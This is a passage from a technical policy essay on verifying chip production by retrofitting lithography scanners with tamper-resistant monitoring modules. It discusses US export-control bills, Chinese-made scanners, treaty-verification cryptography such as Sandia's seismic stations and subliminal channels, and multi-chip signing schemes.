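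That ban would have blocked most retrofits. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) describes servicing under the bill as including repairs, software updates and training, so ASML could not even have sent a scanner the software for signing its log.

The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, publicly backed the chip measures on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), but Congress had not yet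 passed the package.

Faisal reports that negotiators had also softened the servicing rules, so that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban. If that wording survives, it could allow retrofits. The United States could approve maintenance on the condition that the scanner receives a secure module, although nobody involved in the bill appears to have proposed this.

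The Dutch government strongly opposes the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026). The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) in People's Daily Online, the Chinese state newspaper. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued that limits on sales would encourage Chinese companies to build their own machines sooner.

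The greater difficulty for verification is that cutting off service also cuts off access to the scanners. If a cut-off worked as Fedasiuk and Torres hope, the machines would wear out and there would be less to verify. But if Chinese engineers kept them running, the scanners would accumulate unofficial parts and undocumented settings. After two years they would have missed about four rounds of official maintenance, and a baseline inspection would be much harder.

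Continued service would also give the verifier some influence, because a host that removed a module could lose parts and expert help. This influence will shrink as China's own repair industry improves, so governments that want retrofits may get better terms while Chinese fabs still depend on ASML.

The House Select Committee has recommended a more limited technical measure, location tracking for equipment that companies can still sell to China. A tracker could show that someone had moved a scanner to another fab, but not what the scanner was printing. Tracking would still set a precedent for putting monitoring hardware on chipmaking machines.

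### Scanners made in China

Even with full permission, ASML could not retrofit every scanner in China, because it does not make them all. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the state-owned Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group had begun mass-producing immersion scanners. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that the company plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, and that SMIC is among the expected customers. Engineers from SMEE and the lithography start-up Yuliangsheng have joined Aishengna.

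The machines still need testing and are far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC has been testing an earlier Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025, and that the Financial Times compared it with an ASML model from 2008. Nobody has published the new machines' speed or overlay.

Even fairly poor machines could matter to an agreement. If the 25 planned scanners each ran half the time at 100 wafers an hour, each would make 438,000 passes a year, enough for about 4,400 finished wafers. Together they could produce around 110,000 wafers a year, or 1.3 million working AI dies at the low yield of 12 per wafer used earlier. They probably won't reach that output soon, and fabs would use some of them for other chips, but a verifier would still have to account for them.

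Aishengna could build a root of trust into its scanners from the start, which would be easier than fitting one later. But China would be both the inspected state and the manufacturer's owner. If Aishengna alone supplied the reference values, the verifier could confirm only that the scanner ran what Aishengna said it should run. So inspectors would need to examine the designs and source code, watch some of the assembly and take sample boards for testing.

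An external laser monitor would depend less on the manufacturer's honesty, but Aishengna would still have to explain where to attach it. Test wafers and independent light meters would also work on these scanners.

The verifier would also have to know how many machines existed. Many critical components still come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware reports that delays there limited production in 2026. Suppliers' delivery records could therefore help check the declared number of scanners, at least until China makes those parts itself. An agreement would be much easier to start while Aishengna had built only a handful of machines than after it had built hundreds.

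### What carries over from AI chips

Proposals to monitor AI chips face a similar problem, because companies have already installed huge numbers of them. Baker and colleagues distinguish security features inside the chips from devices that inspectors could attach outside. Some internal features are already common, so a firmware update can sometimes build on protected start-up code already in the chip. They warn that chips with inadequate protection may need replacing.

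Old scanner boards resemble those inadequate AI chips. But an AI chip costs thousands of dollars and becomes outdated within a few years, while an immersion scanner costs tens of millions and can work for decades, so replacing a few boards is much more realistic than replacing the whole machine.

Software updates can still be useful without a strong root of trust if the owner has reasons to cooperate. In late November 2026, Faisal reports, Nvidia said that some foreign cloud companies would have to install a program called Fleet Intelligence, which can track their chips so that US officials can audit them. ASML could similarly make a log-signing update a condition of support. This would mostly deter employees and companies that feared losing their supplier, and would be much weaker against a state prepared to modify the machine.

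The external devices are easier to adapt to scanners. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy the data passing between AI chips, and analogue sensors, which measure quantities such as power use. Both could be added to some existing equipment. On a scanner, a tap could record messages between the workstation and the control boards, and a power meter or light sensor on the laser could reveal undeclared exposures.

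The inspectors' method for using sensor readings also applies to scanners. In an AI data centre, they would estimate total computing from measurements such as power use, then check whether the declared work accounted for it. A scanner's verifier would check whether the declared wafers accounted for the laser pulses.

An inspector can check declared AI work by repeating part of the calculation on a trusted computer and comparing the results, but nobody can repeat an old exposure on the same wafer. To check a scanner's declared work, the inspector would have to collect a sample of finished wafers or chips before the host sells or hides them, then measure them and compare the measurements with the records.

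Securing scanners would involve far fewer devices than securing AI chips. China has only several hundred immersion scanners, while Huawei wants 1.6 million dies for its AI chips in 2026. If a secure module and external unit cost $2 million per scanner, including three days of lost production, retrofitting 300 scanners would cost $600 million. That is $375 for each die Huawei wants in 2026, and the equipment would remain in place for later years. However, missing one scanner would matter far more to an agreement than missing one AI chip, because a scanner could print thousands of dies in a few weeks.

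## Could the host and the verifier both accept the same module?

The verifier needs a module that the host cannot alter, while the host needs proof that the module will not spy on it, leak its production recipes or stop its scanner. These demands conflict because the surest way for the host to check a module is to open it, and a good module destroys its keys when anyone tries.

### The reported remote shut-off

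In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. According to the story, as published in the Taipei Times, ASML can shut the machines off remotely as part of servicing and updating them. ASML reassured Dutch officials about this ability when they met to discuss the threat.

All of these claims came from unnamed people. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and US officials did not respond. The closest public statement came from Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who told CNN in 2023 that a military invasion would make the company's factory "non-operable". His quoted words did not mention a remote switch. The story gives few technical details and concerns EUV machines, not the immersion scanners that China owns. It also describes a slower way to stop the machines, which soon fail without ASML's spare parts.

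A Chinese host would be wary of sealed foreign electronics even if its suspicions were unconfirmed. The designs best for verification would worry it most. A module is hardest to bypass when the scanner cannot expose wafers without it, but such a module could also be used to stop production. A module that only copies and signs data can't do that, so hosts would accept it more readily.

The host could also insist that a module have no radio and no incoming connection except one the host relays. The host could then read every incoming message and check that it contained only a random challenge in the agreed format. This would block an ordinary stop command, but not a hidden timer or a trigger disguised as a challenge.

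### How to read every message but forge none

Sandia National Laboratories faced a similar conflict in the early 1970s, when it designed seismic stations to check Soviet compliance with a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything a station sent, so that the United States could not use the station to send other information. The United States had to be sure that the Soviets could not forge a message. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) describes how Sandia's solution developed.

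The 1972 version used a single secret key. The station sent readable data with a short code, which it calculated from the data and the key. The Soviets could read the data at once but could not check the code until the Americans handed over the key. They could then recalculate the code and confirm that it contained no hidden message. To forge data, the Soviets would have had to work out the key before receiving it. To hide a message in the code, the Americans would have had to find a key that produced that message, which was just as hard. Using a new key for each block of data shortened the wait, but the Soviets, as hosts, still had to trust the Americans for a short time.

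Public-key cryptography removed the wait, because the host could have the key for reading messages without learning the key for creating them. The improved system worked like this:

1. The Americans put a secret encryption key in the sealed package with the seismic sensor. Tampering would destroy the key.
2. The package encrypted each reading along with the station's number, the date, the time and a message number.
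3. The Soviets, who had the decryption key, decrypted the message and checked that it contained only the agreed data. They could hold it in a buffer while they did this.
4. The Americans decrypted the message and accepted it only if the expected extra information was there.

The extra information makes forgery difficult. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) gives an example in which each message contains 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros, so a host that sent random numbers would succeed on average once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, attempts. Modern signatures are too long for guessing to work in practice.

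### What third parties need

The Americans had made the secret key, so they could have forged messages. This would not matter if they only wanted to decide their own response, such as leaving the treaty. But if they accused the Soviets before the United Nations, the Soviets could say the evidence was an American forgery, and nobody could disprove that claim.

Sandia considered building one key from secret parts that each party contributed, but practical problems with trusting the equipment ruled this out. Instead, the host, the monitoring state and a third party would each build their own encryption unit, with a key that only they knew. The data would pass through all the units in turn, and everyone would have all the decryption keys. Simmons explains what would happen if some of the parties cheated:

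- If the host published its own key in order to cast doubt on an incriminating message, the other two keys would still protect the message.
- If the host and the third party worked together, the monitoring state would still know which messages were genuine, because they would not have its key.
- If everyone else conspired against the monitoring state, it would know the truth but could not prove it to outsiders.

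A second paper by Simmons from 1988, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concludes that each participant needs to trust only the part it contributed. The paper assumes that the system collecting the data works properly and that cheating can happen only afterwards, when someone forges, changes or resends the data. A scanner's verifier could not assume this, because the host could feed false signals to the signing units.

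The scheme would otherwise suit a scanner well. The host, the verifier and a neutral country could each supply a signing chip, and every exposure record would carry three signatures. The host would benefit too, since nobody could forge a record of hidden wafers without the host's key.

### Messages hidden in signatures

Even if the host can read every record, a signature can contain a hidden message. Many signature methods use a new random number each time, and a dishonest module could replace it with stolen data. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed how it works in a method invented by Taher ElGamal. The signature consists of two numbers, x and y:

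x = wʳ mod p

m = ux + ry mod (p − 1)

Here m is the message, u is the secret key, r is the random number, and w and p are public. "Mod" means the remainder after division. The signer calculates x, then solves the second equation for y.

Suppose p is 23, w is 5, u is 3 and the message is 10. The module wants to leak the number 7, so it uses 7 as r. This gives x = 17 and y = 13, which is a perfectly valid signature. Anyone who knows u can put these numbers into the second equation:

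10 = 3 × 17 + r × 13 mod 22

The only solution is r = 7. The host does not know u, so it sees only a normal signature.

Many modern signing methods use a random number of about 32 bytes for each signature. A scanner that signed 2.4 million records each year could therefore leak about 77 megabytes annually through these numbers, which is probably enough for many recipes. The verifier would need a copy of the secret key to read the leaked data, and it might have kept one if it built the module.

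The best defence is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, as some versions of RSA do. The host can then check that the module could not have varied what it sent. This conflicts with the earlier suggestion to use ML-DSA or LMS against quantum computers, because both let the signer choose some random values. Desmedt, in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed another solution, a practical system that provably has no subliminal channel, and discussed using it for treaty verification.

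### Designing and making a module together

The module's hardware could also contain a back door. Aarne and Petrie propose several ways to reduce this risk in AI chips, and these would suit scanners too.

One way to help the host and the verifier accept the same module is to publish its design. Aarne and Petrie point to open projects such as OpenTitan, which designs security chips, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel. However, experts can miss a subtle weakness in a published design. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design new components together and justify every choice to one another, so that a choice with a hidden purpose would be harder to explain. This would be most useful for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers can't prove its strength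 mathematically as they can for some software.

If the states can't work together, each could supply its own processor to do the same calculation, and the device would lock if the answers differed. On a scanner, locking would let either side stop production with a faulty processor, so it would be better to record the disagreement and call an inspector. Each side could also build its own enclosure, one inside the other.

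A factory could still add a back door to a good design. Aarne and Petrie propose putting representatives of each bloc in the factory, sending chips to randomly chosen testing sites and giving each customer a random selection of the finished devices. They would also test about one device in a thousand in detail, which would include triggering its tamper response and imaging its chips.

That sampling rate is far too low for scanners. A fleet of 300 scanners with three modules each needs only 900 modules, so inspectors would examine about one. With so few needed, the parties could afford to make 1,800, draw lots, take half apart and install the rest. At an assumed $20,000 per module, the extra 900 would cost $18 million, or 3 per cent of the $600 million estimated earlier for retrofitting the fleet. The installed modules should create their keys only after the draw, with both sides watching.

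Taking chips apart would not find every back door. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes research on back doors that change only the electrical properties of parts of a chip, without adding circuits. Another kind needs just one extra logic gate.

### A module made from untrusted chips

Mavroudis and colleagues therefore tried to build a module that would stay secure even if most of its chips had back doors. Their prototype, Myst, has 120 smartcard chips on one circuit board, in 40 groups of three. The chips in each group come from different manufacturers. No chip ever has the whole signing key, and as long as one chip in the group is uncompromised, the others cannot reconstruct the key or forge a signature.

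To create a key, each chip chooses a secret number and calculates a public value from it. The group's public key is the sum of the public values, and its secret key is the sum of the secret numbers, which nobody ever calculates. The chips exchange hashes of their public values before they reveal the values themselves. Otherwise, a dishonest chip could wait to see the others' values and choose one that cancelled them out, leaving it in control of the key.

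To sign a record, chip i calculates:

sᵢ = rᵢ − xᵢe

Here xᵢ is the chip's part of the secret key, rᵢ is a one-time random number, and e is a hash that depends on the record. An ordinary computer adds the three results:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃) − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)e

A single chip with the whole key would have produced the same signature. The honest chip's random number hides its part of the key. It should also scramble any message that a dishonest chip tried to hide in the signature, as long as the dishonest chip could not see that number's public value before choosing its own random number.

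Signing took about 0.52 seconds whether a group had one chip or ten, because the chips work at the same time. All 40 groups together produced 77 signatures a second. A scanner at full speed finishes a wafer every 13 seconds, so one group of three chips would be busy only about 4 per cent of the time.

Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of k chips is secure as 1 − pᵏ, where p is the chance that each chip is compromised. If p is 10 per cent, a group of three has a 99.9 per cent chance of being secure. The formula assumes that the chips fail independently, which would be too optimistic for a treaty. If the host supplied one of the chips, the verifier would have to assume that the host knew that chip's secret, so the verifier's protection would depend on its own chip and the neutral country's.

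Myst has other limits. Any chip can stop its group from signing. Requiring only two of three chips to sign would prevent this, but then two dishonest chips could forge a signature. Mavroudis and colleagues also trust one operator to choose the chips and load them with sound software. Rival states would have no such operator, so they would have to check the software together, and each would keep its own signing key for updates. Myst also protects only the key, so it can't ensure that the records it signs are true.

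Three separate signatures would probably work better for a scanner than one joint signature. They take up more space, but this hardly matters at one record every 13 seconds. Each state could load its own software, and a missing signature would show immediately whose chip had failed to sign.

### Doing without chips that both sides trust

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to monitor AI data centres. Cankaya argues that rival states should not need to trust any of the same chips. Each side would treat all chips made outside its own country as untrusted, even after inspecting them.

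In this system, network taps send the verifier only hashes of a data centre's traffic. The host keeps the original data, receives a copy of everything the taps send, and recalculates the hashes, so it would notice if a tap sent anything else. Later, the verifier chooses a random sample of the hashes, and the host has to enter the matching data into an isolated computer system inside the data centre, which gives the verifier only an answer in a format agreed in advance.

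Much of this would work for scanners. A sealed unit that counts laser pulses could contain only the verifier's chips, because the host would need to check only the unit's output. The host could run its own counter on the same laser, and the two totals should match exactly. Measurements of pulse energy are harder to compare, since two good sensors will always differ slightly, and a dishonest unit could hide data in the last few digits. The parties could prevent this by rounding the measurements before they leave the fab.

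The argument is weaker in three respects. Cankaya's system relies on repeating AI calculations, which has no equivalent for exposures. Its rule about foreign chips would also exclude much of the evidence from inside a scanner. If the scanner's processors came from another country, an American verifier could not fully rely on measured boot and would have to rely more on its own external sensors. Finally, the host must still trust any module that the scanner needs to work, because checking its messages would not stop the module from switching off.

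Cankaya also expects cameras, sensors or guards to watch the equipment, because tamper protection alone may never be good enough against a highly capable state. Chipmakers would not want foreign cameras pointing at their production lines. The cost of the retrofit looks more acceptable. Cankaya wants monitoring to cost less than 10 per cent of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The retrofit estimated earlier would cost $2 million for a scanner worth $56–78 million, or about 3 per cent.

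A verifier would therefore need mutually trusted chips, or something like Myst, if its equipment controlled the scanner, but not if the equipment only watched it.

### What would leave the fab

A chipmaker's doses, focus settings and alignment corrections are trade secrets, but the verifier does not need most of this information outside the fab.

| Data | What the verifier could check | What a competitor could learn |
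|---|---|---|
| Weekly totals of passes and laser pulses | Whether the declared wafers account for the scanner's work | How busy the fab is |
| A hash of all new records, sent every hour | Whether the host has changed a record since | Nothing, if the host adds random numbers |
| Yes-or-no answers about sampled records | Whether the wafers used declared masks | A little with each answer |
| Complete recipes | Exactly how the scanner printed each layer | The chipmaker's process |

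Only the recipes would have to stay inside the fab. The hashes commit the host to its records, but a plain hash would not keep a simple record secret. If the dose was between 10 and 60 millijoules per square centimetre, in steps of 0.1, there would be only about 500 possible doses. Someone who knew the rest of the record could hash it with each one and find the match. The host should therefore add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and reveal that number only if the verifier asks to see the record. The host can safely choose the number itself, because it could not find a second record with the same hash.

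Sending the hash at the same time every hour would hide how many wafers the scanner had processed and stop a module from leaking information through the timing of its messages. If the totals were exact, the host could recalculate the hash, and each message had only one valid signature, a malicious module could hide almost no data in its messages.

The host could hash each part of a record separately and combine the hashes in a tree, as with the daily keys described earlier. It could then show an inspector which mask the scanner had used without revealing the dose. The agreement would have to limit even yes-or-no questions and fix them in advance, because nine well-chosen ones would be enough to identify one dose out of 500.
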